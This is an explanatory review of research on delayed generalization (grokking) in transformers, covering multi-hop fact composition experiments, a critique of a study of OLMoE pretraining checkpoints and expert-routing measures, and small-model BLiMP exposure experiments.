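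For example, suppose the training data states that Ben is 10, Dora is 12, Anna is younger than Ben, and Carl is older than Dora, but doesn't give Anna's or Carl's age. It follows that Anna is younger than Carl. Proving this requires finding both Ben and Dora among many other people. Each entity in a question appeared in more than 50 facts on average, and each connecting entity in more than 900.

A small transformer trained on 563,000 of these facts reached 99.3% accuracy after a delay, using the same circuit as in the simpler task. When prompted directly for the withheld values, it produced most of them correctly, although no training example had contained them.

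This helps explain why it did so well. With more than 50 comparisons for each entity and only 20 possible values, the training data usually leave little doubt about an entity's value. The network inferred and stored these values during training. To answer a test question, it could look up two values and compare them, without searching for a chain of facts.

The researchers gave the same problem to GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading language models of the time. Neither model had trained on the facts, so the researchers included them in the prompt. Some prompts contained all of the roughly 28,000 facts about one attribute, and others contained only about 5,400 relevant ones. Each of the three possible answers was correct equally often, so guessing would score 33.3%.

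| Model | Facts in the prompt | Immediate answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Selection | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | All | 28.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Selection | 37.3% | 12.0% |

Gemini's scores with written reasoning were below chance mainly because it often concluded that the question had no definite answer, which counted as wrong. It did so in 70.7% of cases when it had all the facts.

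Wang and colleagues took these results as evidence for the power of knowledge stored in a network's weights. The comparison was uneven, because the small transformer trained on the facts for hundreds of thousands of steps, while the language models had a single prompt. It is also weak evidence about current models. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, scores 80% on LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* leaderboard, which covers a related test that requires a model to search a graph described in more than 128,000 tokens.

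Language models have also become better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. The LessWrong post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* describes a test with questions about real facts, such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-fact questions and 34% of the three-fact questions correctly. These scores come from finished models, so they cannot show whether the skill appeared late in training.

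## How robust is the result on combining facts?

Wang and colleagues drew their conclusions from small networks trained on random worlds, with few repeated runs. Later teams have confirmed that a transformer can memorize combinations of two facts and, long afterwards, learn to answer new combinations. They have also found limits on which facts this later-learned rule covers, and they disagree about what forms inside the network during the delay.

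### What forms during the delay?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, argue that long training does not give a network a new way of reasoning. They used the same kind of world as Wang and colleagues, in which most atomic facts appear in training combinations (the familiar facts) and 2,000 appear only on their own (the isolated facts). Their networks passed signals through the same layers repeatedly, so both hops could use the same stored facts. With an inferred-to-atomic ratio of 18, one network learned to combine isolated facts in three stages:

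1. By about step 100,000, it had fitted the training data.
2. Over the next 200,000 steps, the bridge entity became readable in its middle layers.
3. It then learned to get from the bridge entity to the answer, and its accuracy stabilized only after step 1 million.

A second network received extra examples that paired isolated facts with familiar ones, with the isolated facts in both the first and the second position. Within 300,000 steps, it answered the test questions in the same way, and the bridge entity was readable whenever the network answered correctly. He and colleagues conclude that the two-hop path forms early for familiar facts, and that the delay is the time a network needs to connect the isolated facts to that path.

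This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that the second hop forms during the delay, but the two teams studied different delays. Wang and colleagues studied the delay between when a standard network memorizes its training answers and when it can combine familiar facts in new ways, at a ratio of 9. He and colleagues used a ratio of 18, where that delay nearly vanishes, so their networks had probably learned both hops by the time they fitted the training data. They measured a later delay, between when a network can combine familiar facts and when it can combine isolated ones. Both findings can be right if a network builds the second hop during the first delay and extends it to more facts during the later one.

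He and colleagues also relied on the logit lens, which cannot show whether the network uses the bridge entity. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, using a standard eight-layer network at a ratio of 7.2. Even while this network was only memorizing, the logit lens found the right bridge entity 92% of the time when the first fact was familiar.

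Ye and colleagues then moved hidden states from one question to another. Their questions used invented symbols, but an equivalent test with real names would take the state that should hold "Warsaw" from "Marie Curie, birthplace, country" and insert it at the same point in "Albert Einstein, place of death, mayor". If the network can reuse that state, its answer should change from the mayor of Princeton to the mayor of Warsaw. Such transplants almost never worked during memorization, but started to work once the network generalized. This supports Wang and colleagues' account, in which the network can find the bridge entity at the start of the delay but cannot yet use it.

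The accuracy curve alone can be misleading. He and colleagues trained another network with extra examples that used the isolated facts only in the second position. Its test accuracy also rose late, but the bridge entity was not readable in its middle layers, so they call this "fake" grokking. An unreadable bridge entity doesn't prove that the network skips the first hop, because Ye and colleagues saw bridge entities stop being readable in a network whose accuracy kept rising. But the difference mattered after training on 2,000 new facts, which the "fake" network could recall but not combine with old ones.

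The other networks did only somewhat better with the new facts. They could use a new fact as the first of two almost immediately, but they needed another long period of training or many more examples to use it as the second, even when they had found the right bridge entity. These networks store each fact in layers that serve both hops, so the lack of a second copy, which Wang and colleagues describe in standard transformers, cannot fully explain the failure.

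### Which facts can a network combine?

Wang and colleagues paired isolated facts only with each other. Ye and colleagues also paired them with familiar facts and found a further stage of learning in standard transformers. Some time after learning to combine familiar facts, the models began to answer questions in which the first fact was isolated and the second familiar. They never learned to answer questions in which the second fact was isolated. On three-hop questions, too, they could handle an isolated fact only if it came first.

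To find out what the second hop requires, Ye and colleagues removed some familiar facts from the second position in all training questions but kept them in the first. The network then failed on new questions that used those facts in the second position, but did as well as before on the rest. It seems to need practice with each fact in that position. Partway through training, the network was also more accurate on facts that had appeared in the second position more often.

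This last result fits the counting argument, because one extra copy of a fact replaces more memorized answers when more questions use that fact. But the result would also make sense if networks learn sooner what they practice more, so it cannot show that efficiency is the cause.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in ordinary sentences. The researchers wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and trained GPT-2 models on them. For one group of people, the training text also contained two-hop statements, in nine mixes of formats. The researchers then trained the models to answer questions about three quarters of this group, and tested them on the remaining quarter and on people who had appeared only in plain biographies.

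Without two-hop statements, models recalled single facts with about 97% accuracy but answered only about 1% of two-hop questions. The format of the added statements mattered a great deal:

| Two-hop statements in the training text | Accuracy, people with such statements | Accuracy, people without them |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the friend or enemy | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that leave the name out | 54% | 1% |
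| Short triples that leave the name out | 71% | 1% |
| Sentences and triples, with and without the name | 76% | 1% |

Spelling out the intermediate step did not help by itself, perhaps because the test questions never name the intermediate person. In some mixes, the models also became worse at recalling single facts about the people without two-hop statements, which could have explained part of their failure. But a Llama-style model trained on the triples without names recalled 99% of those single facts and still answered only 1% of the two-hop questions.

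Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to combinations is necessary, but their design cannot rule out the partial success that Ye and colleagues saw. Friends and enemies always came from the same group, so every question about someone without two-hop statements combined two isolated facts. Because Karmim and colleagues compared final accuracies, their results also don't show whether the successful models generalized late.

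### How much data do longer chains need?

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained 12-layer GPT-2 models on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Their larger world had 500 people and 20 relations, and their smaller one had 250 people and 10 relations. They increased the number of training questions in large steps until accuracy on new questions passed 80%:

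| Hops | Training questions needed, smaller world | Share of all possible questions | Training questions needed, larger world | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 80% | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 40% | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 80,000 | 16% | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, although three chain lengths are limited evidence for an exponential law. The growth seems to come mainly from the number of possible combinations of relations. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops. This restriction leaves 40,000 possible questions, the same number as for two hops.

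Training stopped after 20,000 steps, or 40,000 for four hops in the larger world. The eight-layer network of Wang and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of steps to generalize at a ratio of 7.2, so some failed runs may have been too short. With three hops, doubling the data from 200,000 to 400,000 questions raised accuracy at step 5,000 from about 10% to 100%. The table therefore shows how much data a network needs to learn the task quickly, and less data might be enough with much longer training.

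The order of the questions matters too. When training began with two-hop questions and added longer ones in stages, the models learned four hops from 100,000 four-hop questions, plus 132,000 shorter ones. Mixing in the shorter questions from the start did not reduce the 2 million questions needed to learn four hops.

Yao and colleagues also found that the models look up the intermediate people in successive layers, so longer chains should need deeper networks. In the smaller world, a three-layer model answered 96% of two-hop questions but only 38% of four-hop ones, while a five-layer model answered 95% of the four-hop questions. They prove a lower bound for networks whose attention does not depend on the starting person:

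layers ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H)

where k is the number of hops, p is the number of bits used for each number, d is the width of the network and H is the number of attention heads per layer. For a model of their size using 16-bit numbers, the bound calls for a second layer only when a chain has more than about 1.2 million hops. In practice, the evidence for needing more layers comes from the experiments.

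### Does it work on real facts?

*Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) used questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from Wikipedia. The benchmark's ratio of inferred to atomic facts is only about 0.5. Having few facts per entity limits this ratio, because each atomic fact leads to an entity, and each fact about that entity gives one two-hop combination. If links between entities are random, the two-hop ratio cannot exceed the average number of facts per entity, which was 20 in the world of Wang and colleagues but is often much lower in collections of real facts.

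Abramov and colleagues therefore used a language model to generate more facts and questions:

| Task | Original facts and questions | Facts and questions after expansion | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two places in the same country? | 120 and 60 | 1,000 and 8,000 | 8 |
| Chains, such as a spouse's nationality | 200 and 100 | 800 and 5,000 | 6.25 |

They then trained eight-layer transformers from scratch for up to 300,000 steps, with a high weight decay of 1, and reported the best of three runs. On the comparison task, accuracy reached 100% for new combinations of familiar facts and 96% for isolated facts, up from 59% without the synthetic data. Accuracy kept rising long after the network had fitted its training data, so generalization was still delayed. On chains, the network scored 93% with familiar facts but only 7% with isolated ones. Wang and colleagues had found the same difference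 between comparing and chaining. When full Wikipedia paragraphs replaced the short factual statements in the comparison task, the network learned more slowly and gained little on isolated facts.

The 95–100% benchmark accuracy reported in the paper's abstract applies only to the comparison task with short factual statements. The setting is also not very natural, since about 99% of the comparison questions were synthetic and the original facts concerned places in just five countries. At the stated batch size, 300,000 steps amount to about 17,000 passes through 9,000 examples. The experiment shows that delayed generalization can occur with real names and English questions, but in other ways it is closer to the artificial worlds than to pretraining.

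It is also weak evidence about the ratio, because the expansion gave the comparison task 50 times as many examples. Abramov and colleagues treat a ratio of 3.6 as the approximate minimum for slow generalization, but this was only the lowest ratio that Wang and colleagues tried. Abramov and colleagues also say that false synthetic facts can help, but their main results compare expanded data with original data, which doesn't separate any benefit of false facts from the benefit of having more questions.

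### Can networks learn to combine isolated facts?

Networks that reuse their layers have had the clearest success. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* describes four-layer transformers trained on the world of Wang and colleagues at a ratio of 7.2. These networks send their signals through the same layers a fixed number of times. With one pass, the network never learned to combine two isolated facts. With two passes, it learned to do so after about 7,000 epochs, and with four passes, after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as the network with two passes, always failed.

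This remedy does not remove the delay. The network with four passes fitted its training data by roughly epoch 100 and then learned to combine familiar facts. It learned to combine isolated facts only when its accuracy on familiar ones was nearly perfect. *DiscoLoop* (2026) speeds up the change by passing symbol embeddings, as well as hidden states, from one pass to the next.

Circuit efficiency might explain the last stage, since treating all facts alike may need a smaller weight norm than handling isolated facts separately. Weight decay was weak in these experiments, but its effect could build up over training. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.01, an unused weight would lose about 6% of its size in 100 epochs and 70% in 2,000. However, every run used the same weight decay, so there is no direct test of its effect.

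In a smaller world, the same team trained networks on gradually longer chains. One network, which used a varying number of passes, needed over 1.3 million steps to learn chains of up to four hops, but very few additional steps to learn chains of up to 19. Most of the delay therefore came before the network had found the general rule. Networks could also answer longer chains than any in training if they made extra passes at test time, although too many passes lowered accuracy. An early version of the experiment seemed to show success with 80 hops, but the researchers then found that the last few relations in a chain were almost enough to determine the answer, and they redesigned the data to prevent this.

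Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, kept the standard architecture and added training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, such as "Warsaw → Warsaw". They argue that a network may otherwise represent Warsaw as an answer and Warsaw as an input in unrelated ways. With these examples, GPT-2 models could answer two-hop questions without having been trained on any. When each starting entity had only one possible first relation, accuracy was close to 100%. It fell steadily as the number of first relations rose to nine, even though there was always just one second relation.

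To explain this, Lin and colleagues analyze a simpler model that gives each input symbol a list of scores for the possible answers and adds the lists up. Training moves this model toward the smallest parameter norm that still gives every right answer a fixed lead. This favors tables of scores with few independent patterns:

1. The added examples make the list for "Warsaw" favor both "Warsaw" and "Poland".
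2. The list for "Marie Curie" has to favor "Warsaw". Reusing the existing pattern keeps the norm small, so it comes to favor "Poland" as well.
3. The relation "country" raises the scores of all countries, and "Poland" wins.

The model gets the right answer through a direct link from Marie Curie to Poland, without looking up Warsaw first. If she is also linked to France through her place of death, her list favors both countries, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart by adding up lists. The standard GPT-2 models lost accuracy in much the same way, which suggests they used a similar shortcut. A preference for small norm can therefore lead a model to answer new questions correctly without learning the general rule.

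Lin and colleagues do not describe a delay, and they trained several of their models for only 20 epochs. They found that weight decay or small initial weights helped when there were more relations. But Venuto and Venuto, who also trained without two-hop questions, tried the same kind of examples in a world with 20 relations in both positions. Their network answered no new two-hop questions correctly.

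Venuto and Venuto's remedy was to put a placeholder in front of each atomic fact. Even with this change, accuracy on isolated facts in their smaller world rose only after a delay. The network still had to learn the rule from two-hop questions about familiar facts, and without those questions it failed on both familiar and isolated facts. When only some of the isolated facts appeared in the new format, the network only partly learned to combine isolated facts. In a world of the original size, with the same partial exposure, the network still failed on isolated facts at the end of training, though Venuto and Venuto could not rule out that a longer run would have succeeded.

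## What was found in the checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model?

The networks that learned to combine facts were small, and most of them went through the same data many times. In *Grokking in Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) looked for delayed generalization in the pretraining of OLMoE, a language model that made only 1.3 passes through its training text. They conclude that it does occur, but at different times for different groups of text. They also propose two measures of how the model processes text, meant to track its progress without test questions.

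OLMoE suits such a study because Muennighoff and colleagues released its training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from every 5,000 steps. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers contains 64 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router chooses eight of them for each token. The model therefore uses only about 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters to process each token.

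### How the study worked

Li and colleagues used ten checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 1.1 million, about 120,000 steps apart. They chose four subject areas and report using 10,000 samples of training text and 10,000 test samples for each:

| Area | Training text | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Math | Web pages about mathematics | Problems from the DART-Math collection |
| Code | StarCoder, a collection of programs | HumanEval+, which asks for short programs |
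| Commonsense | Books | CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test |
| Chemistry | Wiki pages containing "Organic Chemistry" | College chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test |

HumanEval+ has 164 problems, and MMLU has about 100 college chemistry questions, so the test samples in those two areas must include repeated questions.

The study then took four steps:

1. **Date the memorization of each training sample.** A sample counts as memorized from the first checkpoint at which its average loss per token is below a threshold, provided that the loss stays below it and within 0.05 of its final value. Li and colleagues set the threshold separately for each area so that 20–25% of the samples would count as memorized before the final checkpoint.
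2. **Fine-tune each checkpoint lightly.** A model fresh from pretraining continues text but often does not follow instructions. The researchers therefore trained each checkpoint for three passes on example questions and answers. They used LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights alone.
3. **Date the success on each test question.** A question counts as learned from the first checkpoint after which the model almost always answers it correctly, with at most one later error. The researchers first removed the 10% of test samples that looked most likely to have been in the training data.
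4. **Pair the groups.** They grouped training samples by when the model memorized them, and questions by when it learned them. They then matched each training group with one test group, using a separate model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning.

### Different delays for different groups

The four areas behaved differently, and no single moment of generalization was visible across the whole model. Before its test performance rose, the model memorized many more samples in math and code than in commonsense and chemistry. An earlier version of the study, *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025), notes that in some areas accuracy rose early and later declined, well before the model had memorized many samples.

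For a closer look, Li and colleagues present four pairs of groups, all from math. The second column below follows from the size of OLMoE's dataset and the number of tokens in each step:

| Text memorized by step | Share of the dataset used by then | Matched questions learned by step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 13% | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 25% | 615,000 | 370,000 |
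| 370,000 | 38% | 855,000 | 485,000 |

The groups that the model memorized later had longer delays before generalization. According to Li and colleagues, this is because harder material takes longer to memorize and then longer to generalize from.

The pattern is based on four pairs, and the dates are rough. The model could have learned the first group of questions at any time between steps 5,000 and 125,000, so the delay for that group could be close to zero. The difference between the two middle delays is far smaller than the gap between checkpoints. Anyone could date these changes much more precisely using the other checkpoints Muennighoff and colleagues released.

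### Had the model memorized the text?

In the arithmetic experiments, memorization meant nearly perfect training accuracy. The standard here is much looser. In one set of checks on chemistry, Li and colleagues tried loss thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 2.0, the model gives the right token a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%, and at 1.5 about 22%. With a loss of 2.0 on a 50-token passage, the model would have less than one chance in 10⁴³ of producing it word for word. It predicts the passage fairly well for a choice among about 50,000 possible tokens, but it has not stored the text.

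In many cases the model could not have stored the text, because it had not trained on it yet. Muennighoff and colleagues shuffled the data, and by step 5,000 OLMoE had trained on about 0.5% of it. If the samples are typical of the dataset, about 99.5% of those "memorized" by then were still new to the model. Even at step 370,000, more than 60% of the dataset was still new to it.

Li and colleagues attribute these early low losses to the model combining things it has already learned, and they accept that earlier studies might have called this generalization. But they distinguish it from the ability to do new tasks, which their benchmarks test.

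That distinction is reasonable, but it changes what the delay means. A model with low loss on new text from the same source has already succeeded on an in-distribution test. The later rise is then on a different kind of task, as in the grammar experiments.

A further problem is that the commonsense samples generally do not seem to be training text. Li and colleagues took them from *dolma v1 7 books*, a dataset of Project Gutenberg texts such as *Peter Pan* and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Muennighoff and colleagues list no collection of books among OLMoE's training data. They used books from Dolma, the larger collection that includes this dataset, to monitor the model's loss during training. Some of these classics may still have appeared on web pages that the model trained on.

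The four delays also don't meet the strict definition's requirement of further training on the same data. OLMoE's first pass through its dataset took about 968,000 steps, and all four delays ended before then. Apart from duplicates, the model trained on about 0.5 trillion tokens of new text during the shortest delay and about 2 trillion, half the dataset, during the longest.

### How selection shapes the curves

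When Li and colleagues plot a group of training samples with a group of test questions, the training loss is flat for a long time before the test accuracy jumps. Much of this shape comes from how they chose the samples and questions. They kept only training samples whose loss stays flat after memorization. They also grouped the test questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them reliably, so each group's accuracy jumps at that checkpoint.

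As an extreme case, suppose a model answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin at each of ten checkpoints. About 625 of the questions will be wrong at the seventh checkpoint and right at the last three. If we plot only those questions, accuracy is about 50% for the first six checkpoints, falls to zero at the seventh, and then rises to 100%, although the model has learned nothing.

Math problems are much harder to guess correctly, so OLMoE probably learned something. But a sudden jump in accuracy on such a group does not show that learning was sudden, because average accuracy over all questions could have risen steadily.

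The remaining claim is that questions improve after the text they resemble. The evidence for this depends on one-to-one matching. The four pairs use up every training group memorized before step 490,000. If the model learned any math questions at steps 245,000 or 370,000, they could be paired only with text it memorized later, which would give a negative delay. Li and colleagues show no pairs with a negative delay.

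Similarity in meaning also does not show that the model learned to answer the questions from the matched text. All the groups in an area cover similar material, so the differences between possible matches may be small. Pairing the groups at random many times would show whether the real pairing gives longer or more regular delays than random ones.

The test format may add to the delay. Muennighoff and colleagues found that when OLMoE had to name the letter of the right answer on MMLU, its score began to rise only at around 1 trillion tokens. They attribute this to models learning to answer multiple-choice questions late. One trillion tokens is about 240,000 steps, so a late gain in chemistry or commonsense could partly come from learning the format. Light fine-tuning might help, but Li and colleagues do not test this.

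Fine-tuning can also raise the score a lot. In the original OLMoE work, instruction tuning raised accuracy on grade-school math problems from 3% to 40.5%. That tuning was much more extensive than Li and colleagues' tuning, but it included the math dataset they used. Their math results therefore measure how well a checkpoint does after practice on math questions, which may differ from what it learned in pretraining.

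### Following the experts

To look for a change inside the model, Li and colleagues traced which experts each sample uses. For every layer, they averaged the router's weights over all the tokens in a sample, ranked the experts by this average, and kept the top experts that together accounted for 70% of the total weight. The resulting sequence of experts across the layers is the sample's pathway.

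They compare two pathways by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Suppose a small model has three layers and two passages about algebra use these experts:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 3, 1 | 5 | 9, 2 |
| Passage B | 3 | 5 | 9, 4 |

If each expert counts as one symbol, turning A into B takes two edits: deleting expert 1 in the first layer and replacing expert 2 with expert 4 in the third. If passage B later starts using expert 1 in the first layer too, the distance falls to 1. Order also matters, so "3, 1" and "1, 3" are two edits apart even though the experts are the same.

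In OLMoE, the average distance between samples was low at first, rose as their pathways diverged, and then fell after the model memorized them. It fell most steeply in the early layers but increased in the last layer. Li and colleagues interpret the overall fall as the model learning shared ways to process related text, which they call "smarter memorization".

Across all four areas, the average distance stayed between roughly 525 and 555, so the later fall was modest, at most about 6%. The routing was far from random at the first checkpoint. Muennighoff and colleagues found that by step 5,000, up to about 60% of the experts chosen for a token were the same as at the end of pretraining, compared with 12.5% by chance. This fits poorly with Li and colleagues' summary that pathways start out random and become structured.

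The second measure follows a single sample through the layers. The router has a list of numbers for each expert, and Li and colleagues average these lists according to how much the sample uses each expert. They then compute the cosine similarity between the averages for neighboring layers. It is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Their formula is

consistency = 1 − average of (similarity / largest similarity for that sample)

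With similarities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, the ratios are 1, 1 and 0.5, and the result is about 0.17. The result would be 0 if all three similarities were 0.8 or if all three were 0.1, because the formula measures how even the similarities are, not how high they are.

Li and colleagues state that higher values of the measure mean more erratic routing, as the formula implies. Yet they report that the measure rises with test accuracy and conclude that routing becomes smoother. If the reported numbers follow the printed formula, they support the opposite conclusion. The researchers may have left out the "1 −" in their calculation, but both versions of the paper contain the same contradiction.

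### Correlations from a handful of checkpoints

Li and colleagues then compared their measures with test accuracy across checkpoints. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together along a straight line, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises:

| Measure | Math | Code | Commonsense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
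| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Training loss, moving average | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

In these results, the pathway measures are far better guides to accuracy than the loss is. The loss should fall as accuracy rises, but several of its correlations with accuracy are positive.

However, the correlations come from very few checkpoints. Li and colleagues also report rank correlations, which compare only the order of the values. If n checkpoints are in perfect order except that two of them tie on one measure, the rank correlation is

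√(1 − 6 / (n(n² − 1)))

This gives 0.9487 for four checkpoints, 0.9747 for five and 0.9856 for six. Li and colleagues report exactly these values for pathway consistency: 0.9487 for math and chemistry, 0.9747 for commonsense and 0.9856 for code. (Five checkpoints with two ties would also give 0.9487.)

A plot in the paper supports this reading. Its caption in the 2025 version mentions a regression on five checkpoints, but the final version omits this. The plot's results match the commonsense column of the table for the three kinds of loss but not for the two pathway measures. For those, the plot gives R² values of 0.91 and 0.89, while squaring the correlations in the table gives about 0.96 for both. In the code column, the rank correlations for pathways fit six checkpoints but some of those for loss fit only five, so the measures may not have been compared over the same period.

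With so few checkpoints from a single run, high correlations are easy to get. Any quantity that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy if accuracy also rises steadily. The step number is an obvious example, but Li and colleagues do not include it in their comparison. A monitor is useful only if it detects something the step number does not, such as a period when accuracy stalls or falls.

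The choice of checkpoints also favors a link between low pathway distance and good performance. Li and colleagues include only checkpoints after accuracy has begun its sustained rise, to exclude the period when the model is guessing, but this leaves out early training, when pathway distance was low and performance was poor. A developer who saw a low distance would therefore need to know whether the distance had already peaked. The memorization rule uses the final checkpoint, so nobody could apply it unchanged to a run in progress.

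In the commonsense plot, the validation loss stays within roughly 0.01 of 2.70. It varies so little that small random differences can determine the sign of the correlation.

### Could something else explain the pathways?

OLMoE's training includes a penalty for using some experts much more than others. Li and colleagues checked whether this penalty, or some other general change in routing, could explain the falling distances by measuring the distance between math samples and code samples at the same checkpoints. That distance went up and down without a clear trend. This comparison, their best control, suggests that the fall within each area reflects something about related texts, although they tested only one pair of areas.

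The fall in distance between math samples could still come from experts specializing by subject. Muennighoff and colleagues found strong specialization in the finished model, including one first-layer expert that handled nearly all the tokens from arXiv papers. If more and more mathematical text goes to the same experts, the distance will fall whether or not the model has already memorized the samples. Li and colleagues calculated their measures only on memorized samples, so to connect the fall with memorization, they would need to show that it is absent or happens later in samples that never met their threshold.

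They also tested routing entropy, which is high when a sample spreads its weight over many experts and low when it concentrates on a few. Entropy matters because concentrated samples have shorter pathways, and turning one short pathway into another takes fewer edits. Across 141,530 pairs of math and code samples from different checkpoints, entropy and distance had a correlation of 0.24, so entropy accounted for about 6% of the variation in distance.

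But that is variation between pairs, which may be much larger than the change in the average over time. Suppose distances range from 400 to 700 across pairs, while the average falls from 550 to 530. A factor that explains little of the variation between pairs could still explain the whole fall of 20. A better control would compare average entropy with average distance at each checkpoint, or divide each distance by the length of the pathways.

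Further checks show that the fall in distance does not depend on a favorable choice of settings. It persisted on chemistry when the researchers varied the loss threshold from 1.5 to 2.0, the permitted drift in loss from 0.03 to 0.05, and the share of routing weight from 50% to 80%. On commonsense, doubling the size of the LoRA matrices left the correlations nearly the same. These checks do not show whether a loss of 1.5 or 2.0 indicates memorization, and they do not test the delay between the paired groups.

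Li and colleagues also trained nanoMoE, a 55-million-parameter model, on about 25 billion tokens of web text. They tested it on four commonsense benchmarks without fine-tuning, which removes one of the concerns about OLMoE. The distance again fell after memorization, and its correlations with accuracy ranged from −0.81 to −1.00.

This makes it less likely that the falling distance is peculiar to OLMoE. But all the rank correlations for nanoMoE are multiples of 0.1, as they would be for five checkpoints without ties, so they have the same weakness. The ordinary correlation between nanoMoE's distance and its accuracy on the ARC-Challenge benchmark is −1.0000, which would be remarkable for real test scores.

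### What the theorem covers

Li and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why simpler pathways should help. For a one-layer mixture-of-experts model, they prove an upper bound on the error on new cases. One part of this bound grows with the effective dimension, roughly the number of independent patterns that the model can easily fit. It is calculated from a table of similarities between the training samples, in which two samples are more similar if they use the same experts:

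effective dimension = sum of h / (h + λ)

Here each h is the strength of one independent pattern in the table, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large changes to the weights. With λ = 1, four patterns of strength 5 give an effective dimension of 3.3. Two patterns of strength 10 have the same total strength but give only 1.8. When samples share experts, more of the strength falls on a few patterns, so the bound can be lower.

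The proof assumes that the router is fixed and only the experts learn. It can therefore compare two models with different fixed routing, but it does not describe a model whose routing changes during training, which is what Li and colleagues want to explain. The proof also assumes lazy training, in which the weights barely move, but the delay in Kumar and colleagues' small networks ended when training stopped being lazy.

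To connect the theorem with edit distance, Li and colleagues trained small models with 16 experts on artificial data. They gave each model a different router and froze it at the start. Models with larger distances between pathways had a higher effective dimension, which supports the link in the setting the theorem covers. In OLMoE, however, pathway distance was also low early in training, when the model performed poorly, so similar pathways are not enough for good performance.

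### A test that could settle the question

The missing experiment would separate the effect of longer training from the effect of new data. Before training, researchers could set aside some passages and questions on one subject. They would then train a model on the remaining passages until its loss on them was much lower than on the held-out passages. That gap would be evidence of memorization, while a low training loss alone would not be. Some smaller pretraining studies already use such a split.

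They would then train two copies of that checkpoint for the same number of additional steps, one only on text the model had already been trained on and the other on new text. If the first copy's answers to the chosen questions improved after a long flat period, the model would meet the strict definition of delayed generalization. If only the second copy improved, the late gain would depend on new data. A third copy, trained only on new text from other subjects, would show whether the gain depends on related material, as the pairing of groups implies.

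This would be expensive but feasible. Pretraining OLMoE took about ten days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips, so training one copy for another 485,000 steps, the longest delay in the study, would take about four days on the same hardware.

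## What do smaller pretraining runs show?

Researchers can train small models several times and search all the training text. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) used this to avoid two weaknesses they see in the OLMoE study. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, and they defined grokking by training loss, without a separate validation set. Muckatira and colleagues tested their models without fine-tuning and divided the test questions by whether a key phrase had appeared in the training text.

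They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. They trained the 60-million-parameter model three times with different random seeds. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model can store 3.6 bits per parameter, which would give this one a capacity of about 27 megabytes. Its training text takes up several hundred megabytes, so the model is not overparameterized.

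The test was BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. For each pair, the researchers identified the shortest phrase that contains both the error and the word that makes it an error, here "this sketches", along with its grammatical version, "this sketch". They call a pair exposed if either version of the phrase appears word for word in the training text, and unexposed if neither does.

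### The lag between exposed and unexposed pairs

Muckatira and colleagues measured the lag as the number of steps between the exposed pairs reaching 80% accuracy and the unexposed pairs doing so. Six grammatical phenomena were suitable for the test:

| Phenomenon | Exposed and unexposed pairs | Lag in each run (steps) | Significant runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, first set | 873 and 127 | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
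| Determiner and noun, second set | 883 and 117 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, first set | 383 and 617 | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, second set | 476 and 524 | 300, 900, threshold not reached | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past forms ("went", "gone") | 234 and 766 | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
| "There is soon to be" against "There is willing to be" | 254 and 681 | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

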